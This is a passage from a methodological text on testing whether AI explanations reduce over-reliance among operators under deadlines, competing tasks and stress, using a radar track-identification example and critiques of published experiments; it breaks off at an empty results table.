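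All three papers use the same 28 people and the same estimates, so a reviewer should count them as one experiment. Everyone who received the AI's estimate also saw its explanation, so the results concern the combined effect of the two.

### Choosing the deadline

Testers can create time pressure with a fixed cut-off, a countdown that people may overrun, or a growing queue. A cut-off gives everyone the same time, but the tester must decide what happens to a track when time runs out. If the system holds fire by default, an undecided operator has in effect chosen "not hostile". The pressure from a countdown depends on how much people care about it, and it can hurry people who have time to spare, as it did with the hotel reviews.

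A queue is closest to many real jobs. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists work through a pile of cases without a time limit for each one, so the countdown in their study may have missed how people behave at work. Suppose a track appears every ten seconds, and operators need nine seconds per track with advice only and 11 with explanations. The advice-only group keeps up indefinitely. The explanation group falls one second further behind with each track, and by the 60th, ten minutes into the raid, a new track waits about a minute before anyone looks at it. The extra two seconds would have been within the limit set earlier for the median response time, and only a queue would reveal the backlog. However, the tester can't set the exact time spent on each track, because operators control it. Fixed cut-offs are better for finding out how much time an explanation needs, and a queue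 is better for checking whether the crew can keep up while using explanations.

Before setting a cut-off, the tester needs to know how long operators take with no AI and no time limit. If the median is 12 seconds, a 30-second limit will put hardly anyone under pressure, and a 12-second limit will affect about half the decisions. The times should come from unaided operators because times from people who had the explanation would already include reading it. By this standard, Swaroop and colleagues' 60-second target was demanding, since people without AI or timers averaged 86 seconds.

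Giving all operators the same time limit puts slow ones under more pressure than fast ones. To study the effect of pressure itself, testers can set each operator's limit at a percentage of their own median unaided time, such as 75% or 50%. But predicting performance in service requires one limit for everyone, preferably taken from the unit's own records or exercises, because the time before a missile arrives doesn't depend on who is on duty.

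Testing at a single deadline can't show where an explanation stops helping, but four time conditions are enough for a rough curve. If operators take a median of 12 seconds unaided, the tester might use no limit, 12 seconds, eight seconds and five seconds. The range should include the time operators expect to have in service.

Testers should assign different people to different deadlines. In Swaroop and colleagues' first experiment, 159 participants alternated between five-minute periods with and without timers. Those who began without timers sped up when the timers appeared and stayed fast after the timers were removed. Across all periods, over-reliance when advice came first was 51% without timers and 56% with them, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.13). The 18-point rise appeared only when each person worked entirely with or entirely without timers. If there are too few experts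 for separate groups, the tester can randomise the order and check whether the result holds in each person's first block, before the effects of time pressure can carry over.

The tester should record whether operators looked at the explanation, ideally with an eye tracker. Spillner and colleagues logged the time between the suggestion and the final answer, but participants could have spent that time reading the explanation or rereading the student's data. Requiring operators to press a key to see the explanation gives a clear record, but the key press takes time, and the test then covers only explanations shown on request.

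### Plotting accuracy against time

A tester can compare conditions by plotting each one as a point on a graph, with average decision time along the bottom and accuracy up the side. The best results are at the top left. If one condition is both faster and more accurate than another, there is no reason to choose the other on these two measures. In the alien experiment with timers, advice first (74%, 41 seconds) beat no AI (51%, 44 seconds) on both. Asking people for their own answer first gave 76% but took 55 seconds, so the choice between the two kinds of advice depends on whether 2 percentage points of accuracy justify 14 more seconds.

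At those speeds, a person would treat about 29 patients in 20 minutes when shown the advice first and about 22 when answering first. The advice-first group would get more patients right because it would treat more of them, but it would also accept about seven faulty recommendations, compared with four in the answer-first group. A clinic with a long queue and mild illnesses might prefer to show the advice first, while a crew deciding whether to shoot might not. Emergency medicine faces the same choice. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) identifies a trade-off between accuracy and time as a barrier to giving trauma teams AI recommendations, even though the teams made more correct decisions with AI support.

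Testing at several deadlines gives a curve of accuracy against available time for each condition. If the curves for advice only and advice with explanation cross at seven seconds, the explanation helps operators who have longer than that and harms those who have less. Tracks with no decision should again count as errors, and tracks the AI labels correctly should be plotted separately from those it labels incorrectly.

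### Testing whether the deadline changes the benefit

To find out whether an explanation helps less when time is short, the tester must compare its benefit at two deadlines. Statisticians call the difference between the two benefits an interaction. If *A* is the over-reliance rate with advice only and *E* the rate with an explanation, then

interaction = (*A* − *E* at the long deadline) − (*A* − *E* at the short deadline)

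Suppose 160 operators label radar tracks, with 40 in each of four groups.

| Deadline | Advice only | Advice with explanation | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 40% | 28% | 12 points |
| 5 seconds | 55% | 51% | 4 points |

The deadline cuts the explanation's benefit by two-thirds, from 12 points to 4, so the interaction is 8 points. If individual operators' rates have a standard deviation of 20 points within each group, the standard error of the interaction is 20 × √(4/40) = 6.3 points. The 95% confidence interval then runs from about −4 to 20, so the interaction is not statistically significant. The best estimate is still that most of the benefit has gone, and the lack of significance does not justify concluding that the deadline made no difference or that the laboratory result carries over to combat.

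A significant benefit at 20 seconds (interval 3 to 21) and a nonsignificant one at five seconds (−5 to 13) don't prove that the two benefits differ. In the alien experiment, a real example of this problem, timers raised over-reliance by 18 points when advice came first and by eight when people answered first. Based on the published standard errors, the ten-point difference has an interval of about −7 to 27, so the experiment does not establish that asking for an answer first protects people from pressure.

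The pathology experiment was too small to establish whether the countdown changed the benefit of the AI. The AI reduced the experts' average error by 1.8 percentage points without the countdown and by 3.1 with it, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.46). The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −2 to 5 points for the change in benefit, so the countdown might have eliminated the benefit or more than tripled it.

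To claim that a result transfers, the tester must decide in advance how much lost benefit is acceptable, then show that the whole interval lies below that figure. This takes many operators. With separate groups, measuring an interaction as precisely as the benefit at a single deadline takes four times as many operators in total. In the radar example, narrowing the interval to five points either side would take nearly 1,000.

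The test needs fewer operators if each one works both with and without the explanation, in random order and under a single deadline. The tester then measures how much the explanation helps each operator and compares these benefits between the deadline groups. If the benefits have a standard deviation of 15 points, 80 operators would give an interval of about seven points either side of the estimated difference between groups. However, operators may apply what they learn from the explained tracks to the unexplained ones.

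If the unit only wants to know whether to install the tool, the tester can skip the interaction and measure the benefit at the deadline operators will face. In the radar example, the smallest worthwhile improvement was ten points. An estimated benefit of four points at five seconds, with an interval from −5 to 13, is below that threshold but doesn't rule out a benefit of ten points. The tester would therefore need to test more operators at the five-second deadline, but not at 20 seconds.

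## Testing while the operator has other work to do

Unlike a deadline, other work lets the operator take longer over a track, but only by taking time from another task. An air-defence operator may have to answer the radio, watch the state of her launchers and keep a log while new tracks appear. Spending two seconds reading an explanation for each of six tracks a minute takes a fifth of her time. Her decisions about tracks may improve while she misses a radio call that a friendly patrol is returning, and a tester who scored only the track decisions would record the improvement but not the missed call.

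### How tasks compete for attention

Conflicts between tasks are usually explained by multiple resource theory, developed by the psychologist Christopher Wickens. According to the theory, people have several pools of mental capacity that can fill up independently, and two tasks interfere most when they need the same pools. *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2023) lists the four distinctions that define the pools: the sense through which information arrives, the form in which the brain encodes it (words or spatial patterns, for example), the stage of processing, and the kind of response, such as speech or a hand movement.

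Reading a line of text beside a track takes the operator's eyes off the rest of the radar picture. It also makes a radio message harder to follow, because she has to process words for both. If a synthetic voice reads the line aloud, her eyes are free, but the voice may drown out the radio. A coloured symbol needs no words, though she still has to look at it. The theory therefore helps a tester predict which of the operator's other tasks will suffer, but not by how much. An explanation could also free some of her attention for other tasks. If the line of text saves her a look at the second screen, she may answer more radio calls.

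### An experiment with US Army aviators

The US Army laboratory that compared trust ratings with the use of automation has since tested how much information an automated assistant should show a busy pilot. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, recruited 24 qualified aviators who averaged about 2,600 flight hours. Each used a desktop simulator to do the same four kinds of task as in the earlier experiment, all at once: responding to warning lights, retuning a radio, tracking a target with a joystick and keeping two fuel tanks near a set level.

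An assistant could take over any of these tasks and do it about as well as a novice. A computer model estimated the aviator's workload from the tasks under way. When the estimate rose above an upper limit, the assistant took over a task or offered to do so. When the estimate fell below a lower limit, the assistant gave a task back or offered to do so.

Every aviator completed four ten-minute runs, in an order that varied between aviators. In two runs, a "transparent" display included a panel with the workload estimate, the two limits and some settings for changing how the assistant chose. In the other two, an "opaque" display had only the switches for each task. With each display, handover was voluntary in one run and forced in the other. In the voluntary runs, a switch changed colour to suggest a handover, and the aviator decided whether to make it.

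Vogl and colleagues combined their measures into overall tests of workload, situation awareness and trust. They report that the transparent display raised workload (p = 0.002) and lowered situation awareness (p = 0.005), but did not reliably increase trust (p = 0.098). Voluntary handover improved awareness (p < 0.001) and trust (p = 0.002) but had no reliable effect on workload. The researchers recommend opaque displays and voluntary handover as the default, with transparency on demand or in quieter phases of a flight.

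Several of their own averages contradict the finding about workload.

| Measure | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary | p for display |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 | < 0.001 |
| Warning-light score | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 | 0.001 |
| Radio score | 47.7 | 61.7 | 40.8 | 76.7 | 0.56 |
| NASA-TLX workload | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 | 0.77 |
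| Awareness: comprehension | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.006 |
| Awareness: projection | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 | < 0.001 |
| Return looks at tracking task | 4.08 | 3.19 | 3.05 | 2.82 | 0.009 |

Vogl and colleagues print the scores in the first three rows with a minus sign, so that a higher number always means more workload. This table omits the minus sign, so higher scores in those rows mean better performance. Of the ten workload measures, only multitasking efficiency and the warning-light score differed reliably between displays, and both were better with the transparent one. Neither NASA-TLX nor the ratings aviators gave every 30 seconds differed reliably. Among the awareness measures, comprehension was lower with the transparent display but projection was about twice as high, although Vogl and colleagues write in their conclusions that projection was better with the opaque display.

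The minus signs may have caused a mistake later in the analysis. Vogl and colleagues also reduced the workload measures to seven statistical components, but the degrees of freedom they report for the overall test (1 and 23) belong to a test of a single score. The sign of such components is arbitrary, so a higher combined score doesn't necessarily mean a heavier workload. Unless the researchers can explain the discrepancy, the experiment is evidence that the panel changed how the aviators worked, but not that it added to their workload.

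Even if the direction of the effect were settled, the experiment would provide little evidence about explanation tools for AI advice. The panel showed the state of the automation, and there was no learned model whose reasoning it could reveal. Aviators had no labels to accept or reject, so the experiment did not measure a rate of over-reliance. The panel also came with extra settings, which could account for any effect. The task battery is much simpler than flying, and ten-minute runs at a desk by 24 people are little evidence for a rule about cockpits.

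Some of the measures are doubtful too. In one comprehension question, the researchers asked which tasks the assistant had recently automated. This is easier to answer for someone who has just chosen those tasks herself, which may account for part of the benefit of voluntary handover. When measuring trust, the researchers treated less time spent watching an automated task as better, but the assistant performed at only about 80%, so an aviator had good reason to keep watching. When measuring awareness, they treated frequent looks at the tracking and fuel tasks as good. An aviator who kept checking the fuel while the assistant managed it could therefore score well on awareness and badly on trust for the same behaviour.

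### Priority and the checking of alerts

A busy operator also has to decide which task to neglect. *The Effect of Workload and Task Priority on Multitasking Performance* (Alami, El Iskandarani and Riggs, 2025) studied that choice with 30 people who did several drone-control tasks at once. An AI system raised alerts for one task and gave a level 1 explanation, limited to basic perceptual information. Each person worked at low, medium and high workload, with the AI-supported task given either low or high priority.

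As workload rose, people did worse on the AI-supported task and relied more on the AI, especially when the task had low priority. They also checked fewer alerts, even though many were false. But only priority significantly affected how much they used the explanations, so a tester who measured only that use could have missed the drop in checking.

Alami and colleagues describe the greater reliance as proper offloading because it let people attend to other tasks. Whether it was proper depends on how much harm the unverified false alerts would have caused. Alami's doctoral dissertation, *Improving Explainable AI (XAI) Integration in High-Stakes Environments*, is less favourable, concluding that high workload and low priority both impair the proper use of explainable systems. One possible reason is that explanations under load can anchor people to the AI's view of a problem, so that they look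 for evidence that fits it and miss errors, as *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* argues.

Every condition in the drone experiment included the explanation, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done better or worse without it. Its main lesson for testers is that instructions about priority can change the result. Volunteers told that the tracks matter most will probably use an explanation more than a crew whose standing orders put the radio first.

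### Hard decisions and busy operators

A single difficult decision can also create a heavy workload, so experiments on difficulty are easy to mistake for evidence about multitasking. In *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance*, Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues (2024) asked 34 people to identify objects in 240 pictures blurred by varying amounts of visual noise. Participants had six seconds for a first answer, then saw the AI's answer and decided again. The AI identified 80% of the pictures correctly. For half of the pictures, participants also saw a heatmap. The researchers estimated the mental workload of each decision from brain activity recorded by electrodes on the scalp.

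People relied on the AI appropriately when their workload was low, and did better with it than either they or the AI did alone. Under high workload, they relied on it too much and lost that advantage. The heatmaps had no significant effect at either workload level. A heatmap shows where to look but doesn't make the image there any less noisy, so it may not have made the hard cases easier to check.

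Participants in this experiment had no second task. They were like an air-defence operator with one ambiguous track. An operator with a clear track and three people calling her on the radio could judge the track easily if she had a moment to look at it, and a short explanation might still help her. Explanations don't always fail on hard decisions either. In *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*, a study of spacecraft fault diagnosis, performance fell when the evidence was uncertain, but the more advanced explanations helped most in those cases.

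Another spaceflight experiment uses a task closer to the changing situations operators face. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human-Autonomy Teaming Task* (Boyer, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) compares types of explanation in a dynamic simulator and measures performance, workload, trust, situation awareness and preference. Measuring all five together is worth copying because it lets a tester see whether the explanation people prefer is also the one that takes them the most effort.

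### Why studies disagree about workload

In studies cited by Sanneman and colleagues, explanations sometimes lowered workload, sometimes raised it and sometimes made little difference. The reviews cited in the uninhabited-vehicle paper found that transparency did not generally increase workload. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) combined results from their team's experiments with the vehicle task and found that a fuller display lowered perceived workload, shortened decision times and made people's use of the advice more accurate.

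Part of the disagreement comes from the task. Choosing a vehicle was the only job in those experiments, so the display never drew people away from other work. In *Supporting dynamic change detection*, people had several tasks, and some were given a table of recent changes in the situation. Those with the table rated their mental load at 7.2 on average, against 6.3 for those without it (p = 0.020), and the table was less effective than in earlier single-task studies. The researchers suggest that busy people lacked the capacity to make full sense of it. A list of changes doesn't explain AI advice, but reading either one takes attention away from other tasks.

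The content of the display also matters. The fuller vehicle display showed the results of calculations that people would otherwise have had to attempt themselves. Similarly, *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness* (2025) found signs that high-level indicators, which summarise a situation for a robot's operator, can reduce workload and speed up reactions. The Army panel, by contrast, showed aviators an estimate of how busy they were but did no part of their tasks, such as tuning a radio or filling a tank.

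Studies also differ in how they measure workload. On the NASA-TLX questionnaire, the Army aviators reported no reliable difference between displays, so on that measure the experiment agrees with the reviews. But an operator who is already working as hard as she can may give the same rating with an explanation on screen, even if she leaves more of her other work undone. In *A Capacity Coefficient Method for Characterizing the Impacts of Automation Transparency*, Fallon, Blaha and colleagues propose calculating how efficiently a person processes information at each level of transparency, but demonstrate the method with data from only one participant.

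If detail is what costs attention, a designer needs a way to decide how much to remove. Sanneman and colleagues use a method from information theory called the information bottleneck. Let *X* be the details of a case, *Y* the quantity to explain and *Z* a shorter summary of *X*. The method looks for the summary that maximises

*I*(*Y*; *Z*) − β *I*(*X*; *Z*)

The first term measures how much information the summary gives about *Y*, in bits, and the second measures how much detail it keeps. A larger β produces a simpler summary, which might suit a busier operator. In the researchers' experiments, which involved navigating a grid and collecting coloured samples, people reported more workload when the summaries were more complex, and understood less when the summaries predicted *Y* less accurately.

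A summary that is quick to read may be useless for catching mistakes. "Three hostile signs" is quicker to read than "Steep descent; no transponder reply; off airline route". But an operator who knows that a friendly jet has a broken transponder can discount the missing reply only if the display shows it.

### Building the other tasks into the test

The other tasks should come from the operator's real job, because an artificial task may demand a different kind of attention. The interviews and observation that identify which decision to explain can also show what else operators do while making it. For the air-defence test, suppose they answer the radio, watch launcher status lights and log each engagement. The tester keeps all three tasks because they use the ears, eyes and hands respectively. If another crew member keeps the log in real operations, the operator shouldn't keep it in the test.

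The tester then gives every group the same task priorities, taken from standing orders where they exist. A points system makes these concrete. For example, an operator might lose one point for a missed radio call and five for a wrong decision about a track. Without shared priorities, some operators will put the radio first and others the tracks, and these differences may hide the effect of the explanation.

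The tester should vary the load by changing the number of radio calls, while keeping the tracks and their timing the same. Sending more tracks would also leave less time for each one, so the tester couldn't separate the effects of workload and time pressure. In a pilot run with advice only, the tester could adjust the number of calls until operators miss about 3% at low load and 10% at high load. If operators miss none even at high load, the calls aren't drawing their attention from the tracks. If they miss most of the calls, they have given up on the radio, and an explanation can't make them miss many more.

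Suppose each operator in the main test sees 60 tracks in half an hour, and the aid labels 12 of them wrongly. The operator also receives 10 radio calls at low load or 40 at high load. Under-reliance and the other tasks stay the same in every group.

| Load and display | Over-reliance | Radio calls missed |
|---|---|---|
| Low, advice only | 40% | 3% |
| Low, advice with explanation | 28% | 4% |
| High, advice only | 50% | 10% |
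| High, advice with explanation | 42% | 22% |

On the tracks alone, the explanation still helps at high load, reducing over-reliance by eight percentage points, compared with 12 at low load. With 12 wrong labels, that means each operator avoids about one mistake. But the explanation also raises the share of missed calls by 12 percentage points, or about five of the 40 calls. It is therefore worth having at high load only if accepting a wrong label does more than five times as much harm as missing a call. Under the points system above, the gain and the loss almost exactly cancel out.

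The tester can also check whether the explanation did anything that a change of orders would not. Suppose another high-load group gets advice without explanations and is ordered to put the tracks first. If this group also accepts 42% of wrong labels and misses 22% of calls, the explanation only shifted attention from the radio to the tracks, which the unit could have done with orders alone. If the group has to miss 35% of calls to reach the same 42%, the explanation made checking more efficient.

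### Always on, on request or by phase

If an explanation helps in quiet periods but demands too much of operators in busy ones, they could be allowed to call it up when they want it. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in two studies with the vehicle task. When people could choose, they selected the fuller display on 41% of missions, and more often on those that seemed difficult. But having the choice did not make their use of the advice more accurate than a fixed display of either kind did. The risk attached to a decision did not affect how often they chose the fuller display. People may therefore ask for an explanation when they feel unsure but not when they are confidently wrong, even if a mistake would have serious consequences.

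These studies are a weak test of whether showing reasons on request helps busy operators. The fixed fuller display sped up decisions but did not improve accuracy either, so there was little benefit for an on-request display to preserve. Participants also had no other tasks. Operators with other work would have to decide whether to see the reasons and then press a key, which adds to their workload, and they may stop asking as the load rises. The tester should record requests separately at low and high load, and check how many of the aid's wrong labels passed without a request.

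With the phase-dependent display that Vogl and colleagues recommend, the operator does not decide when to see an explanation. Their experiment tested neither this display nor the on-request one they also recommend. In the air-defence test, the display might show the full line of reasons when fewer than four tracks are waiting, and a single decisive reason when four or more are. The tester should fix that rule in advance. The short version should also carry a mark showing that more reasons exist, or operators may think the aid found only one.

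A fair trial of the phase-dependent display should measure over-reliance in both quiet and busy periods, and missed radio calls in busy periods. In quiet periods, the display should reduce over-reliance as much as the one that is always on. In busy periods, operators using it should miss no more radio calls than the advice-only group. A display that met both standards could still be a poor choice if most of the aid's mistakes come during large raids, because it would then hide the aid's reasons when operators most need them.

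Another option is to explain how the aid works before the operator gets busy. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, tested this in a simplified task about avoiding collisions at sea, with an aid that was sometimes wrong. Telling people beforehand which attributes the aid used made them follow it more and perform better. Such a briefing takes no attention during the task, so it is an easy condition to add. However, operators can't learn from it why the aid labelled a particular track hostile.

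## Bringing in serious consequences and stress

A tester can overload and hurry an operator, but she still knows that nobody will die if she is wrong. That knowledge may change how she uses an explanation, and the tester can't remove it by putting people in danger. The tester can, however, imitate some of what makes a combat decision serious and test whether doing so changes how much the explanation helps.

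### The ingredients of high stakes

For an air-defence operator, high stakes combine several things:

- Loss to herself: a missile that she lets through may destroy her post.
- Harm to others: if she fires on a friendly aircraft, its crew may die.
- Accountability: her commander, or a board of inquiry, will ask why she fired.
- Irreversibility: she can relabel a track, but she can't recall a missile.
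- Fear: her heart races and her attention changes, whether or not the danger is real.

Personal danger and the risk of killing the wrong people don't always occur together. A drone operator far from the target may kill the wrong people and have to answer for it, but is in no danger herself. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado thought their own lives were at risk. The two pressures can also conflict, because fear for her own life gives an operator a reason to fire, while concern for a friendly crew gives her a reason to wait. Raising the stakes in a test may therefore make operators more likely to fire or more likely to wait, depending on which pressure the scenario emphasizes.

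### Careful checking or deference

If people weigh the effort of checking against the harm from a mistake, they should check more when the stakes are higher. In the earlier example, an operator needed 80 seconds to catch a wrong label without the explanation and 20 seconds with it, and she would spend at most 40. Now suppose she would spend up to 100 seconds because a mistake could harm a friendly crew. She checks with or without the explanation, so it doesn't help her catch more mistakes, although it still saves six seconds per track. If an explanation reduces over-reliance less at high stakes, this may be because operators without it are already checking more.

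Stress could have the opposite effect. J. A. Easterbrook proposed in 1959 that emotional arousal narrows the range of cues people use. This helps when it shuts out distractions, but a frightened operator might notice only the track and the word "hostile", and miss the second screen and the aid's reasons. She might also defer to the aid because she doubts her own judgement, or because following it will be easier to defend. Over-reliance would then rise with the stakes, and an explanation would help only if she still noticed it.

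### What each method can imitate

| Method | What it reproduces | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for accuracy, or deductions for mistakes | Loss to oneself, on a small scale | Harm to others, and usually fear |
| Scenario and role | The duties and priorities of the job | Any real consequence |
| Vivid simulated harm | Some reluctance to hurt people | Danger to oneself, and harm that lasts beyond the test |
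| Having to justify decisions | Accountability | An inquiry that could end a career |
| Mild physical or social stressor | The body's stress response | A link between the stress and the decision |
| Staged emergency | Surprise, urgency and perhaps fear for oneself | Actual danger, and any effect on people who suspect a trick |

### Large payments

Money is the easiest stake to vary. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) gave 1,236 students in Nairobi problems that people often get wrong. After some unpaid questions, about half the students, chosen at random, could earn a bonus of $1.30 for a correct answer. The others could earn $130, more than the median participant's monthly income.

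Students offered the larger bonus took 39% longer but did little better. Their scores rose significantly on only one task, from about 38% to 48%. Its questions have wrong answers that come to mind quickly. For example, when told that a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together and the bat costs 100 more than the ball, people tend to answer that the ball costs 10, but anyone who adds up the prices will see the mistake. On harder problems in probability and logic, the larger bonus made no significant difference.

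A larger bonus didn't reduce anchoring either. Students compared an unknown quantity with a number based on their phone number and year of birth, then estimated the quantity. Although the number was plainly irrelevant, each extra point on it raised their estimates by about half a point, whichever bonus they were offered. If an AI's label works as an anchor, as Swaroop and colleagues argue, higher stakes alone may not reduce its effect on an operator.

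Enke and colleagues suggest that the students lacked the right way of looking at the problem. If so, a good explanation might supply this when effort can't, and stakes and explanations would help more together than separately. This is only a hypothesis, because their experiment had no AI advice or explanations. It has some support from Vasconcelos and colleagues, who found that a bonus reduced over-reliance. However, people in Tatasciore and colleagues' vehicle task did not ask for the fuller display more often when a decision carried more risk, though that risk existed only in the scenario.

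### Simulated decisions to kill

A scenario can also make harm to others vivid. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed people photographs of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. Participants then had to find and kill enemies in a simulation without harming civilians. The briefing explained that sparing an enemy would also lead to civilian deaths, a detail worth copying because it meant that never firing was not a safe choice.

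In each of 12 trials, the participant saw eight aerial pictures for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant said which symbol it had carried. A robot that had introduced itself as fallible agreed or disagreed at random. The participant then answered again and chose whether to fire a missile.

| Measure | Laboratory (135 students) | Online (423 adults) |
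|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answer changed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decision to kill or spare reversed when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Second answer right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

If first answers were equally accurate whether or not the robot later disagreed, the laboratory figures imply that people gave up 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones, so they deferred often, but more when they were wrong. The online figures imply that people gave up 70% of their right answers and 62% of their wrong ones, which seems to conflict with Holbrook and colleagues' statement that people in both experiments gave up wrong answers more readily.

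These results seem to favour the prediction of deference, but they are weak evidence that high stakes cause it. Everyone received the same grave briefing, so the experiments can't show whether people would have deferred less over a harmless subject. Once the symbol disappeared, participants had nothing to check the robot's answer against, and they never learned who was right. The online group rated the robot's ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9, and it is reasonable to follow a partner who seems better at the job. The robot gave no reasons, so the experiments tested advice alone. The researchers also acknowledge that the task was not particularly stressful.

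Participants changed "civilian" to "enemy" less readily than "enemy" to "civilian", which suggests some reluctance to kill even in a simulation. Vivid harm may make operators more sceptical of "hostile" labels and less sceptical of "not hostile" ones, which is another reason to score the two separately.

### Explanations and poisonous mushrooms

Researchers in Austria tested explanations in mushroom picking, where a mistake can be fatal. In the first of three studies, Leichtmann, Humer and colleagues (2023, *Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior*) asked 410 people to imagine gathering mushrooms for a stew with the help of an app. The app showed likely species and whether the mushroom was edible. Some participants also saw explanations, in the form of similar pictures and a heatmap, and they made more correct decisions than those who didn't. A lesson on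 how the AI worked made no difference to performance, unlike the briefing in the ship-collision task.

The researchers then built an artificial forest at an arts festival, with birdsong and the smell of pine, and had visitors hunt for model mushrooms. *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust* reports that explanations again improved decisions among the 328 people whose data the researchers used, but some earlier results on self-reported trust did not recur. In a third study of 501 people, *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking*, explanations that showed similar pictures helped most. Explanations seemed most effective when they gave people a reason to doubt a wrong classification or to trust a right one. For example, a heatmap that highlights the background instead of the mushroom should make people suspicious.

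This fits the idea that explanations help when people can check them, since anyone can compare a mushroom with a picture. But "high-risk" describes only the topic of these studies, because the participants were in no danger from the mushrooms. The studies are good evidence that explanations can help in a task about danger. They don't show whether danger changes the benefit, since participants faced none and no group did the same task with a harmless subject.

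### A staged fire

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) staged an emergency in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* to make people feel that they were in danger themselves. A robot guided volunteers to a meeting room, and it guided some of them badly. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When a volunteer opened the door, the robot was pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. A doorway marked with exit signs was nearby, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*

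All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although half had just seen it perform poorly. Follow-up trials brought the total to 42 volunteers. TechRadar's *In an emergency, humans are too trusting of robots* describes them as mostly college students.

Few other experiments combine a machine's advice with an apparent threat to the person receiving it, and the result suggests that people defer to the machine. But no participants chose between the same exits without smoke, so the emergency may not have caused the deference. The robot carried a lit emergency sign, and people may have assumed that the building's managers had put the robot there for a fire. It also gave no reasons for its directions. It would be simple to add a group that received a reason people could easily check by looking, such as "front exit blocked by smoke". The fire and drone experiments share an author, Alan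 Wagner, so they are not fully independent evidence of over-trust.

### Soldiers in survival training

Survival courses expose military personnel to far more stress than an experimenter could justify creating. Students on the US Navy course evade capture, then spend three days in a mock prison camp. They go without food and sleep, and during a half-hour interrogation an instructor may slap them, punch them in the abdomen or slam them into a wall. *Misinformation can influence memory for recently experienced, highly stressful events* (Morgan, Southwick and colleagues, 2013) reports that the students' stress hormones rise higher than those of people making a first skydive.

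An earlier study from the same group, *Accuracy of eyewitness memory for persons encountered during exposure to highly intense stress* (Morgan, Hazlett and colleagues, 2004), tested whether 509 personnel could recognise their interrogator a day later. Talan reported in *Eyewitness accounts highly flawed, study says* that after a high-stress interrogation, 30% chose correctly from a live line-up, 38% from a spread of photographs and 49% from photographs shown in sequence. Recognition was better after a milder interrogation. The study's design is unclear from press accounts, because Talan describes two groups, whereas Police1 reports that each person went through both interrogations.

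The 2013 study tested how false information affected the memories of 861 personnel. Of 158 who answered neutral questions, 16 (10%) wrongly remembered a telephone in the interrogation room. Another 372 were asked leading questions, including a request to describe the telephone, and 365 of them (98%) reported one, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Ah yes, I remember it well*. The researchers also raised the rate of false photo identifications from 53% to 91%.

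Neither study involved an AI or an explanation. The 2004 results show that severe stress can impair people's memory of a face, even one they have had to watch for half an hour. This gives some support to the idea that stressed operators take in less. Everyone in the 2013 study had been under stress, so it can't show whether stress made people more suggestible.

Both studies are relevant to measuring an operator's behaviour. After a stressful run, her account of which reasons she read may be wrong, and a question such as "Did the missing transponder reply make you doubt the label?" could suggest the answer to her. The tester should record what she looked at during the run and ask neutral questions afterwards.

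### Accountability and mild stressors

Telling people they will have to justify their decisions is cheap and safe. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) told some students in a simulated flight task that they would have to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Those students made fewer mistakes caused by following an automated aid or waiting for its prompts. This favours the prediction that people would check carefully, though the aid did not explain its advice.

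In their review *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Lerner and Tetlock concluded that people think more critically when they don't know what their audience believes, and tend to conform when they do. An operator may therefore follow the aid more if she knows her commander trusts it. An explanation could also give her a ready-made defence ("the aid said it was off the airline route"), which might make her less inclined to check. The tester should use an interviewer whose opinion of the aid the operator doesn't know.

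Researchers often create bodily stress by having people hold a hand in ice water, or give a speech and do mental arithmetic in front of unfriendly judges. Both methods can be brief, and participants can stop at any time. But the stress comes from the water or the judges, whereas an operator under attack fears the track she is trying to classify, so her attention may narrow onto it instead of moving away. Timing also matters because the heart responds within seconds, but the stress hormone cortisol takes 20 minutes or more to peak.

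Giving operators more to do is a poor way to create stress, because it also leaves them less attention for the explanation. Lin (2017), in *The Impact of Automation and Stress on Human Performance in UAV Operation*, had people supervise several simulated drones, including a task in which they authorised weapon release. The level of automation changed how much people relied on it but did not affect their workload. More frequent events raised both distress and workload, so a tester who saw reliance change in the busier condition could not tell whether distress or workload was responsible. Short deadlines cause the same problem. Lin measured engagement, distress and worry with a short questionnaire before and after the task, which is a practical way to check whether a stress condition has worked.

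### Adding stakes to the track-identification example

For the air-defence test, the tester could run two versions with the same tracks, deadlines and radio calls. One presents the session as a trial of a new display. In the other, operators first meet the crew of the friendly patrol on video, and know they will have to explain two randomly chosen decisions to an officer from another unit. At the end, they see which aircraft they destroyed. In each version, half the operators get only the AI's advice, and half also get its reasons.

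Testing this package can't show which of its parts caused a difference. But few trained operators are available, so it is a better start than a separate experiment on each part. If the package changes how much the explanation helps, a later experiment can test the parts separately.

Suppose the results for "hostile" labels are as follows.

| Version and display | Wrong labels accepted | Right labels accepted | d′ |
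|---|---|---|---|
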